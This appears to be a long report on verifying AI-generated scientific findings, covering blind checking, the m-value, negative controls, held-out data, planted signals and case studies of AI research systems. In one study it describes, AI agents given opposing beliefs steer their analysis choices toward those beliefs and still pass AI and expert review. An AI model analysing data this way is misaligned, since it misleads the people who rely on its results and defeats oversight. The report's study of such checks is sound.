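The Kosmos raters knew each claim before they tested it, which can make errors that support the claim harder to notice. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, tested this on 1,036 applicants for research posts at the World Bank. The applicants read about six real trials in which a type of teaching programme had raised test scores, then analysed data from an invented trial of a similar programme.

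The data used 99 as a code for missing scores. Applicants who forgot to remove these values would find either a benefit of about 0.15 standard deviations or a harm of about 0.16, depending on which version of the data they had been randomly assigned. The correct answer was close to zero. Applicants were almost 20% more likely to notice the mistake when it made the programme look harmful, a result they didn't expect.

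Experienced scientists might do better than job applicants, but coding errors are common in published work too. Ferman and Finamor cite a large replication project that found them in a quarter of recent studies from leading economics and political science journals.

This experimental evidence supports keeping a human team blind to the AI's result. But a blind team may still expect the same answer because it has read the same papers.

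Checkers who only read a report seem to miss most errors. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), peer reviewers in controlled trials found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses that researchers had inserted into manuscripts, and training helped little.

### Opposite conclusions that passed review

An analysis can also mislead without containing an obvious error. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents the same data and question but opposite beliefs. For instance, some agents were told they were scientists who wanted much tougher immigration laws, and others that they wanted much looser ones. All were told to analyse the data rigorously, and none was told to look for a particular result.

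The four questions were whether immigration affects support for welfare, whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of gut bacteria affects body weight. Miao and colleagues ran 20 agents for each belief on each question, 160 in total. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 as its main finding. The results below come from the 137 chosen analyses that passed review by another AI model.

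On all four questions, the agents' findings differed in line with their assigned beliefs. In the immigration data, the pro-immigration agents tended to find that immigration increases support for welfare, while the anti-immigration agents tended to find that it reduces support. The two groups' average estimates of the change in support differed by 2.0 percentage points for each percentage-point rise in the immigrant share of the population.

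Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which removed any real relation with welfare attitudes. The two groups still reached opposite conclusions, with a gap of 0.8 points. Shuffling can leave a pattern by chance, but such a pattern would push both groups in the same direction, so the gap must have come from the agents' choices.

The logs show that the two groups got nearly identical results in the first round. The gap grew as they tried different models, and grew again when each agent chose which model to report. In one case, two agents saw almost the same small negative association. The anti-immigration agent treated it as evidence that immigration reduces support. The pro-immigration agent suspected that other differences between countries were responsible and decided to adjust for them. Either response would look reasonable in a finished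 report.

To see whether people would object, Miao and colleagues asked reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics to examine 40 of the analyses of the real data. Three reviewers assessed each one from a summary about as detailed as a published paper, without knowing that the analyst was an AI or which belief it had been given. For 31 of the 40 analyses (78%), at least two of the three reviewers found no major error.

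Miao and colleagues conclude that the opposing results came from sound analyses. The ratings only weakly support this, because reviewers agreed little more often than they would have by chance. Their average agreement was 0.30 on Gwet's AC1, a measure similar to kappa that works better when most verdicts are the same. This means two reviewers gave the same verdict about 60% of the time. Reviewers passed 69% of the analyses on average. If they had passed that share at random, two reviewers would have agreed 57% of the time, and a majority of three would have passed 77% of the analyses, close to the actual 78%. The ratings are therefore better evidence that experts could not tell good analyses from bad ones using a summary than that most of the analyses were good.

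Other reviewers may have noticed more. Borjas and Breznau report in *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration* that, in the human project the immigration question came from, peers gave lower scores to the methods of teams with strong views for or against immigration.

If a human team shares the beliefs built into an AI system's instructions, the two could agree on the direction of an effect that doesn't exist. This might not be visible in the final reports, which is another reason to ask both sides for their logs.

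### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose a way to measure how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could reasonably have done. They call it the m-value, short for multiverse value. A p-value imagines repeating one analysis on new samples of data, whereas the m-value keeps the data fixed and varies the analysis:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one) and (share at or above it)

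The m-value is near 1 for a result in the middle of the range and near 0 for a result at either extreme. To estimate the range for the immigration question, Miao and colleagues used agents with pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral instructions. The agents produced more than 6,000 analyses, of which 4,392 passed an AI review. The whole exercise cost about $100.

One human team had reported a negative effect more than 12 standard errors from zero, which is overwhelming evidence by the usual standard. Only about 1.5% of the agents' analyses gave a result as strongly negative (an m-value of 0.03). The middle 95% of the agents' estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval from a single analysis.

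Of 897 analyses by human teams, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05. If the teams had drawn their analyses at random from the same range as the agents, the share would have been 5%. Miao and colleagues see this as a sign of selective reporting. But human teams may use more varied methods than AI agents do, which would also put more of their results at the extremes. About 20% of the human analyses used a type of model that the agents never tried.

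The m-value also depends on which agents, instructions and reviewers produced the range. Rebuilding the range with a different company's model changed little, and the two versions agreed on 93% of the human results that fell below 0.05. However, both sets of agents may have left out the same methods. The range also mixed different measures of immigration, so part of its width comes from differences in the question being tested.

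A correct result can have a low m-value if most analysts overlook a fault in the data and one corrects it. A wrong result can also have a high m-value, because every analysis in the range uses the same data. In the cancer microbiome case, an analysis of the faulty table could have had an m-value near 1.

The m-value is most useful in a human check when the AI and the human team agree. If both results are near the middle of the range, the conclusion probably doesn't depend on an unusual choice. If both are at the same extreme, the checker should find out which choices the two analyses shared and whether those choices were justified.

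### Scientists favour ideas like their own

In some human checks, an expert judges whether the AI's idea is plausible. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, collected such judgments from 6,749 scientists. They gave AI models the background and research puzzle from each scientist's recent paper, but not its hypotheses, and asked the models to propose their own. Each scientist then rated five of these ideas for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their own willingness to adopt them.

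Scientists rated ideas that resembled their own hypotheses as more probable and more feasible, but less novel. They were also more willing to adopt these ideas, even after Bao and colleagues controlled for the other three ratings. A language model measured similarity on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. An idea that scored 0.1 higher on similarity was rated about a third of a point more probable, on what appears to be a nine-point scale.

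This could be bias or knowledge. The scientists had just studied these questions, and if their data had supported their own hypothesis, a similar one was more likely to be true. Bao and colleagues did not test whether the ideas were true, so we can't tell from the survey which explanation is right.

An expert who confirms an AI's hypothesis may mostly be recognising an idea they already knew. If the expert and the AI both got it from the same papers, the expert's approval adds little evidence. Approval from someone who had expected a different answer would be more informative. A checker can identify such people by asking team members to write down what they expect before they see the AI's hypothesis.

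AI models also proposed fewer hypotheses of "no effect" than the scientists did. A human team that checks only the models' hypotheses will therefore spend nearly all its time on claims that something has an effect.

### Finding out why two analyses disagree

When the AI and the human team disagree, the checker can go through both analyses step by step and compare the number of samples left after cleaning, the definition of each variable, the group averages, and the final estimate. The checker then finds the first step where the analyses differ and reruns one of them with the other side's choice at that step. If the results now match, that step explains the disagreement. If they don't, the analyses also differ at a later step.

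For example, suppose an AI system finds a correlation of 0.70 between a gene and the response to radiation using 16 cell lines, and a human team finds 0.45 using 14 of them. When the checker reruns the AI's code without the two cell lines the team left out, the correlation falls to 0.46, so they explain nearly all of the difference. The checker still needs to know why the team excluded them.

| Reason for leaving out two cell lines | Type of disagreement | What follows |
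|---|---|---|
| The team's software failed to match two names with different spellings | Mistake | Correct it and compare again |
| The measurements for those two were unusually noisy | Defensible choice | Report both estimates, because the result depends on this choice |
| The team thought the question was about one subtype of breast cancer | Different question | Agree on the question, since both estimates could be right |

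Checkers can also make mistakes. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a project to reproduce papers from a machine learning conference. The organisers withdrew a claim that one paper's result was wrong. The reproduction had compared running times in different units.

A choice that looks technical can also change the question. In the immigration data, an analyst who compares countries with one another asks whether those with more immigrants have less support for welfare, while an analyst who compares each country with itself over time asks whether support falls as immigration rises. Among the agents' analyses, the first comparison made a positive result more likely, and the second made it less likely.

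Analysts sometimes identify the step where their analyses differ but disagree about what kind of difference it is. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, studied 71 of the human teams that had analysed the immigration data and reported that the teams' political views influenced their results. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the published numbers but argued that the effect depended on a coding error that effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams.

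The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* explains that Borjas and Breznau had compared teams only with others from the same academic discipline. Four teams were alone in their category under this classification of disciplines, so they dropped out of the comparison. The effect disappeared under other classifications that kept these teams in. Auspurg and Brüderl fitted 84 models, and the effect was statistically significant only in the original one and two close variants.

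In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) say the claim of a coding error is "simply false". Counting models can't settle this, because one well-justified model could be better than 81 poor ones. A good reason for the original classification that doesn't depend on the result would help their case. Without one, the result looks fragile whether or not anyone calls the classification an error. The dispute also weakens a comparison by Miao and colleagues, who calculated that their agents reproduced 72% of the gap between pro- and anti-immigration human teams, but it doesn't affect the gap between the agents themselves.

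Checkers should also examine some cases where the AI and the human analysis agree. If they look for mistakes only after a disagreement, they will correct the errors that caused it but leave shared errors in place. The agreement rate will then rise with each round of corrections, even if the remaining results are no more accurate.

### When the AI system is the better analyst

In *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026), a human team spent about 45 hours trying to reproduce the results of a 1996 paper from its data. An AI system did about as well overall and better on some of the results. The human team found that the 1996 paper left some details unclear, which created a risk of "force-fitting", or adjusting choices until the numbers matched. Checkers who do this will agree with the result they are checking, but their agreement adds little evidence that it is correct.

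There is a good argument on the other side, which is that a weaker analyst can still help by making different mistakes. Suppose that 10% of an AI system's hypotheses are true, and that its analysis supports 90% of the true ones and only 5% of the false ones. A positive result from the AI then gives a probability of 67%. A human team checks it, and wrongly rejects 20% of the true hypotheses that the AI supports. The value of the check depends on how many of the AI's false positives the team rejects:

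| AI's false positives that the team rejects | Probability if the team agrees | Probability if the team disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89% | 33% |
| 50% | 76% | 44% |
| 20% | 67% | 67% |

In the first row, the team is a much worse analyst than the AI, but its agreement still raises the probability from 67% to 89%. In the last row, the team rejects true and false hypotheses equally often, so its verdict doesn't change the probability. A team's general accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its value as a checker, which depends on how well it does on the cases the AI gets wrong. A reviewer who notices only a quarter of errors may be close to the last row.

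A checker who is less accurate than the AI should rarely overrule it. Suppose an AI and a human team each answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions about a dataset. The AI is wrong on 5% and the team on 20%, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 230 questions, and the team will be wrong on 190 of those. Always accepting the human answer would raise the number of errors from 50 to 200, but investigating the disagreements could uncover 40 of the AI's 50 errors.

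Direct evidence on how much people add is still limited. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) argues that human oversight makes AI-assisted social science reliable, but one of its main experiments had only 20 runs per condition, and it treats its results on how different safeguards combined as exploratory. Bao and colleagues simulated a research field in which AI speeds up studies but gives them all the same bias. A mixture of human and AI work produced more knowledge than full automation, because extra studies average out random errors but not a shared bias. This result follows largely from the assumption that AI studies share a bias and human ones don't, but people can share one too, as the group-selection modellers did.

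The best use of human checkers probably changes as AI systems improve. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* recommends leaving mechanical verification to AI, while people assess its results and help when instructions are ambiguous. The Kosmos ratings suggest that people are most needed to check interpretation, where raters rejected 8 of 19 statements. People can also contribute outside knowledge, as in the cancer microbiome case. A team with 45 hours to check a strong AI system will probably find more by asking how the laboratory collected the samples and whether the explanation makes biological sense than by recalculating correlations.

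## Tests that separate a real effect from a shared mistake

To expose a shared mistake, a checker needs a test that would probably fail if that mistake had produced the result. The most common mistake is to check a hypothesis in the same sample where it was found.

### Finding and checking a hypothesis in the same sample

Suppose an AI system has measurements of 1,000 unrelated variables in 100 patients, and none of them has anything to do with how the patients fared. Chance will still produce correlations. About 50 of the variables will be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the strongest correlation will be about 0.33, positive or negative. Any one variable has only a 0.0007 probability of reaching that, but the probability that at least one of 1,000 does is

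1 − (1 − 0.0007)^1000 ≈ 0.50

The system reports a correlation of 0.33 for this variable, with a p-value of 0.0007. A human team that analyses the same 100 patients will get the same correlation, whether or not the variable matters in other patients. The team's agreement rules out a calculation error but is no evidence that the result wasn't due to chance. If the variable has no real effect, the expected correlation in 100 new patients is zero, and 95% of the time the observed correlation will fall between −0.20 and 0.20.

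The problem gets worse with more variables and fewer patients. In *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013), with samples of 60, the strongest chance correlation was higher among 6,400 variables than among 800. By the calculation above, it would typically be about 0.48 with 6,400 variables and 0.42 with 800. Scores that combine several variables leave even more room for chance, and *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015) calculates how strong the best combination will look when none of the variables matters. Larger samples help a great deal, and with 1,000 patients, the strongest of 1,000 unrelated correlations is only about 0.11.

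A standard correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 1,000 tests, that gives 0.00005, so a p-value of 0.0007 would not pass. A human team can apply this correction only if it knows how many tests the AI system ran, so it has to get that number from the system's logs. *CONFIRM* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that controls which brain-imaging results an AI agent may report. It corrects for the largest of three counts: the tests the agent declared, the tests in its history, and the tests its code ran.

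### Held-out data and new cohorts

The most direct protection is to set some patients aside before the AI system sees the data, then test the finished hypothesis on them once. Testing on this smaller group makes real effects harder to detect. A true correlation of 0.3 will be significant 86% of the time in 100 patients, but only 56% of the time in 50.

Held-out data can also leak into the search. If a patient appears in the file twice, one record can end up on each side of the split. If someone normalises all the samples together before splitting them, the held-out values affect the others. If the AI system tries ten versions of its hypothesis on the held-out patients and reports the best, those patients have become part of the search. Whoever holds the held-out data should release them only after the human analysts and the AI system have finalised their analyses.

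Data from held-out patients still come from the same study and share its faults, so a new cohort collected by another hospital or laboratory is a stronger test. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), which presents an AI platform for brain imaging, says of its own results that checks within one dataset make an analysis easier to audit but do not replace independent replication.

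The new cohort has to be large enough to detect a smaller effect than the original one, because failure in a small cohort is only weak evidence against a hypothesis. A search tends to pick variables whose correlations chance has exaggerated, so even a real effect will usually look smaller in new data. If the true correlation between *CDO1* and the radiation response is 0.5 instead of 0.70, a test on 16 new cell lines would have only about a 50% chance of detecting it as significant. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 29 cell lines.

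### Matching the test to the mistake

| Possible shared mistake | Test that can expose it | What can survive the test |
|---|---|---|
| A chance pattern in this sample | Held-out data or a new cohort | With held-out data, any fault that affects the whole study |
| A fault in cleaning, software or a reference database | Processing the raw data again with different tools | A fault in the measurements themselves |
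| A habit of finding effects whatever the data | Shuffled labels and other negative controls | Faults that shuffling removes along with the effect |
| A biased instrument | Measuring some of the same samples with a different kind of instrument | An unrepresentative sample |
| A real correlation with the wrong causal explanation | An experiment that changes the proposed cause | A difference between the laboratory model and real patients |

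Reprocessing the raw data exposed the human DNA in the cancer microbiome study. Differences in software version can also confound results. Wei and colleagues' system withheld the finding that healthy older people have larger ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, because the version of the image-processing software varied with participants' age and the analysis had not accounted for it. A revised analysis that included the version passed every check, and its result replicated in held-out data.

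A laboratory can sometimes test an instrument without a second one. For the cooled mouse brains, the laboratory could run pure samples of the main compounds through the same machine to check that the software had named them correctly. It could then measure a few of the brains by another method to check the amounts.

### Shuffled labels and other negative controls

A negative control is a test on data that cannot contain the effect, so any effect an analyst reports is an error. The simplest way to make one is to shuffle the labels, for example by randomly reassigning "responded" and "did not respond" among the patients.

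In *Phantom Evidence*, Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) argue that the control must go through the whole analysis, including the rules for choosing which result to report. In their illustrative example, one analysis gives a convincing result 2% of the time when there is no effect. An analyst who tries 20 independent analyses and reports the best will get one 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%, of the time. If a real effect looks convincing 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio falls from 45 to 2.7. A checker who ran only the final analysis on shuffled data would measure the 2% rate and miss the increase caused by choosing the best result.

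Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, tested OpenAI's Codex on 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question. Codex analysed each dataset 100 times as it was and 100 times with every column shuffled, scoring its answer each time from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). The researchers also varied details that should not matter, such as the column names or a hint about the expected answer. They trusted a "yes" only if the average score was above 50 and the scores differed clearly from those on shuffled data. Five datasets met both requirements and five met neither. The remaining dataset had an average score of 55.8, but its scores overlapped too much with those on shuffled data. A single run could have produced a "yes" on some of the datasets that failed.

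Shuffling every label has a blind spot. Suppose a machine reads 2 units too high on Mondays, and a laboratory measured 30 of its 40 treated samples on a Monday but only 10 of its 40 untreated ones. The treated samples will look higher by

2 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 1 unit

even if the treatment does nothing. A full shuffle removes this difference along with any real effect, so an AI system that reports nothing in the shuffled data will look trustworthy. The checker should instead shuffle the labels only among samples from the same day. That keeps the 30–10 imbalance, so the 1-unit difference remains, and the checker can see that the day produced it.

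Wei and colleagues found that AI systems have trouble judging this kind of fault. They built 150 negative controls, each with a deliberate flaw, and compared their system with four other ways of deciding what to report. The alternatives accepted 23% to 38% of all the controls, but 79% to 100% of the 42 in which the two groups came mostly from different scanning sites. Language-model judges accepted these even though their evidence included the link between site and group.

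Wei and colleagues' own system applies fixed rules. Its strictest version accepted none of the 150 controls, but it also withheld 59% of the claims that published research supported, mostly because the effects did not appear in a second dataset. They designed most of the flaws in the controls to match the rules, so the perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. The rule about sites works only when somebody has recorded the site.

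A few tests without an error do not establish a low error rate. The review step in *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* accepted none of 16 invalid analyses, but its true error rate could still have been as high as 19%. Checkers should therefore run dozens of shuffled copies where they can.

### Random genes in the radiation biology audit

Another kind of negative control leaves the data intact and compares Kosmos's genes with random ones. For the DNA-repair hypothesis, Nusrat and Nusrat drew 10,000 random sets of five genes, calculated the same correlation for each set, and counted how many correlations were at least as strong as the one for Kosmos's set. They did the same with 10,000 random single genes for *OGT* and *CDO1*, and with 5,000 random sets of 12 genes for the prostate cancer score.

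| Kosmos's claim | Result with Kosmos's genes | Random genes or sets that did at least as well | Nusrat and Nusrat's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five DNA-repair genes predict the p53 response | Correlation −0.40 | 75.6% | False |
| *OGT* predicts how strongly radiation suppresses a group of genes | Correlation 0.23 | 34.1% | Not significant |
| *CDO1* predicts how strongly radiation activates another group | Correlation 0.70 | 0.39% | Well supported |
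| A 12-gene score predicts the return of prostate cancer | Concordance 0.613, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect | 1.7% | Uncertain |
| | Hazard ratio 2.46, the rise in risk for each unit of the score | 37.4% | |

The prostate result shows why the choice of control matters. A standard test of the hazard ratio gave a p-value of 0.007, and a human team that repeated the test would have agreed that the score predicts recurrence. Yet more than a third of random scores had a hazard ratio at least as large. Nusrat and Nusrat think that many genes reflect how fast cells are dividing, which predicts recurrence. The score may well be related to recurrence, but these 12 genes do not clearly predict it better than others. Shuffling the labels would not have revealed this, because it only tests whether the score is related to recurrence at all.

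The DNA-repair hypothesis could not have passed a conventional significance test on this dataset. Four cell lines can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a perfect correlation between rankings, positive or negative, would occur by chance one time in 12.

The 0.39% figure for *CDO1* is right only if Kosmos did not find the gene by searching this dataset. Nusrat and Nusrat suggest that papers on metabolism and stress may have guided the choice, and Kosmos's logs could show how many genes it tried first. The *CDO1* hypothesis is the best supported of the three, but it still needs a test in other cell lines.

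### OpenScientist and the shuffled myeloma data

Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026), in *OpenScientist*, used both a new cohort and a negative control. OpenScientist is an open-source AI research system, run here on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system first analysed gene activity in 99 samples from different stages of multiple myeloma, a cancer of the plasma cells in bone marrow. It proposed that the disease progresses when plasma cells can no longer deal with misfolded proteins.

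OpenScientist then tested four hypotheses from this analysis on 162 samples from another group of people. It also tested them on a copy of the data in which the researchers had shuffled the disease stages without telling it. It found support for three of the four hypotheses in the real data. It found a much weaker signal in the shuffled copy, but attributed this to how the data had been processed.

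| Genes whose activity differed | Real data | Shuffled data |
|---|---|---|
| Between any two stages | 6,653 | 582 |
| Between healthy cells and the first precursor stage | 615 | 112 |
| Between the first and second precursor stages | 268 | 27 |

The large gap between 6,653 genes in the real data and 582 in the shuffled data is good evidence that the real data contain differences between stages. But 582 is surprisingly high for data with no real differences, because OpenScientist used a correction that should usually leave no genes in that situation. This one shuffle may have left a pattern by chance, or the analysis may produce too many false positives. Roberts and colleagues list statistical faults in the system, including a failure to correct for tests across its cycles of analysis. They report that the shuffled data did not support the three hypotheses, but later acknowledge that some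 hypotheses remained statistically supported in randomised data.

The fourth hypothesis was that the most important change happens between the two precursor stages. OpenScientist rejected it in both datasets because more genes changed at the earlier step. Roberts and colleagues count this as a real biological insight, partly because the two datasets agreed. However, the same ordering appeared in the shuffled data, where the stages mean nothing, so it may not reflect biology. It could come from group sizes, which affect how many differences a test can detect and which shuffling leaves unchanged.

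A typical run costs less than $10, so for under $1,000 the researchers could analyse 100 shuffled copies of the data and find out how often chance alone produces 582 genes or this ordering.

In another case study, OpenScientist and a separate human analysis agreed on which blood marker best predicts the build-up in the brain of amyloid, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease. The researchers ran the OpenScientist analysis ten times while improving their instructions and data, and the agreement came from the final version. At first, OpenScientist read empty cells as zeros, so it counted people with no brain scan as having a negative scan. Correcting this was sensible, but the researchers' help makes the final agreement weaker evidence of what the system can do on its own.

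### Blind analysis and planted signals

In a blind analysis, the analysts cannot see the real result until they have fixed all their decisions. A third party might rename the groups A and B, so that nobody knows which one received the treatment, or add a secret number to every estimate. The analysts clean the data, choose a model and correct their code before the third party reveals the secret. They then report whatever result comes out. This stops them from looking for errors only when they dislike the answer. It works for AI systems too, if the third party also hides gene names that a model might recognise.

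A planted signal tests whether analysts can find an effect that somebody has secretly added. The best-known example comes from LIGO, a pair of detectors in the United States that look for gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space caused by events such as the merger of two black holes. Before anyone had detected one directly, the scientists at LIGO and at Virgo, a similar detector in Italy, agreed that a few colleagues could secretly add fake signals, or none, and keep the details in a sealed envelope. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) reports that they added the signals by moving the detectors' mirrors.

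The LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *"Blind injection" stress-tests LIGO and Virgo's search for gravitational waves* describes a fake signal planted to test the search. The detectors recorded the strong signal on 16 September 2010, and the teams calculated that noise would produce such a coincidence about once in 7,000 years. They looked for a fault that could affect detectors thousands of kilometres apart, and the only plausible one they found was a planted signal. They wrote a paper announcing the discovery, an independent committee checked the work, and everyone voted that the evidence was sufficient. The teams learned that the signal was fake on 14 March 2011, when they opened the envelope that revealed whether one had been planted.

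The analysis correctly found a signal in the data, but hundreds of scientists had agreed on an astronomical event that never happened. More analysts could not have helped, because a fake signal in the detectors looked the same to all of them. The possibility of a fake also gave the scientists a reason to doubt whatever they believed, and it affected how they worked. Slides from LIGO (2017) describe scientists torn between staying up all night for a Nobel Prize and going to bed because it was probably a test.

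The exercise also exposed mistakes in the test. The teams had identified two black holes in one part of the sky, while the planted signal was meant to represent a black hole and a neutron star in a different part. The people who planted it had used old software with two bugs. Once the analysts accounted for the bugs, they recovered the right answer.

Planted signals can also reveal signals that an analysis misses. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) reports an earlier exercise in which a fake signal arrived while the ground was shaking at one detector. A rule for discarding poor data removed that period, so the signal was missing from the main list of events.

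Planted faults, suggested earlier as a way to measure shared errors, work the same way. Suppose a checker plants ten faults, such as swapped labels, and the AI misses four while the team misses five. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss about two of the same faults. If all four of the AI's misses are among the team's five, the two sides probably share a weakness, since unrelated misses would overlap this much only 2.4% of the time. The main limitation is that the checker can plant only faults somebody has thought of.

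### Testing causes in the laboratory

*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) points out that data-analysis agents have no direct access to the experiments that could refute their claims. To test a causal claim, people usually have to change the proposed cause and see what happens.

In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) compared drug targets suggested by Google's AI co-scientist with targets chosen by a researcher. They asked the system how epigenetic changes, which alter gene activity without changing the DNA sequence, might contribute to liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. The system suggested blocking three targets: a family of enzymes called HDACs, and the proteins BRD4 and DNMT1. Gary Peltz, one of the researchers, chose two other targets from the literature.

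The team tested drugs against all five targets in organoids, small clusters of human liver tissue grown from stem cells. They gave the organoids a substance that causes fibrosis and measured how much each drug reduced the fibrosis.

| Target | Chosen by | Drugs tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDACs | AI co-scientist | 1 (vorinostat) | Blocked fibrosis without toxicity |
| BRD4 | AI co-scientist | 3 | All three blocked fibrosis without toxicity |
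| DNMT1 | AI co-scientist | 1 | Did not reduce fibrosis, and was toxic |
| EZH2 | Peltz | 1 | Did not reduce fibrosis |
| SMARCA2/4 | Peltz | 1 | Did not reduce fibrosis |

This experiment is good evidence that vorinostat and the BRD4 drugs reduce fibrosis in these organoids. The three BRD4 drugs are especially useful because an unrelated side effect of one drug is unlikely to explain all three results. But the organoids lack immune cells, which matter in liver disease, so the drugs may work differently in patients. EZH2 drugs reduced fibrosis in two mouse models but failed in the organoids, and this experiment doesn't show which of these models is closest to a human liver.

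The comparison between the AI and the human is much weaker. If two of the five targets were going to work whoever chose them, there would be a 30% chance that both were among the AI's three. If the AI's targets worked two times in three and a scientist's one time in three, researchers would need to test about 35 from each to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. One scientist's two choices are also weak evidence of what other experts would have picked.

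The AI's side was not entirely its own work either. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* says that experts selected the three top-ranked hypotheses. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that vorinostat had already reduced liver fibrosis in rodents, so the system may have found a promising idea in the literature instead of inventing one. Several of the researchers also work for Google's parent company. These facts affect how much credit the AI deserves, but not whether vorinostat works.

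### Which tests to run first

When money is short, a checker should start with cheap tests that are likely to eliminate a false hypothesis. The checker should read the logs first, because it may take only a few hours to find out whether the hypothesis came from this dataset and how many others the system tried. The checker can then divide the cost of each remaining test by the probability that the hypothesis will fail it, and run the tests with the lowest ratios first. The costs and probabilities below are invented for illustration.

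| Test | Cost | Probability of failing | Cost divided by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI analysis of shuffled copies | $500 | 20% | $2,500 |
| Existing data from another laboratory | $2,000 | 40% | $5,000 |
| Reprocessing the raw data | $4,000 | 15% | $27,000 |
| Human reanalysis of the original data | $5,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| A second instrument | $8,000 | 10% | $80,000 |
| A laboratory experiment | $50,000 | 50% | $100,000 |

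Checking a hypothesis in this order costs about $25,500 on average, compared with about $58,700 in the reverse order, assuming that testing stops at the first failure and that failures are unrelated. The same hypotheses survive in either order.

The order of the tests depends on the case. A checker who already suspects a faulty reference database should reprocess the raw data first. If an approved drug acts on the proposed target and a laboratory already has suitable organoids, an experiment may be cheaper than finding a new cohort. If a hypothesis fails only in a small cohort, checkers should run a larger test before abandoning it.

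If there is money for only one human analysis and a second dataset exists, the team should usually analyse the second dataset. Agreement with the AI's result would then be evidence against both a chance pattern and a coding error. If the results disagree, the checker can run the AI's original code on the new data to see whether the data or the analysis caused the difference.
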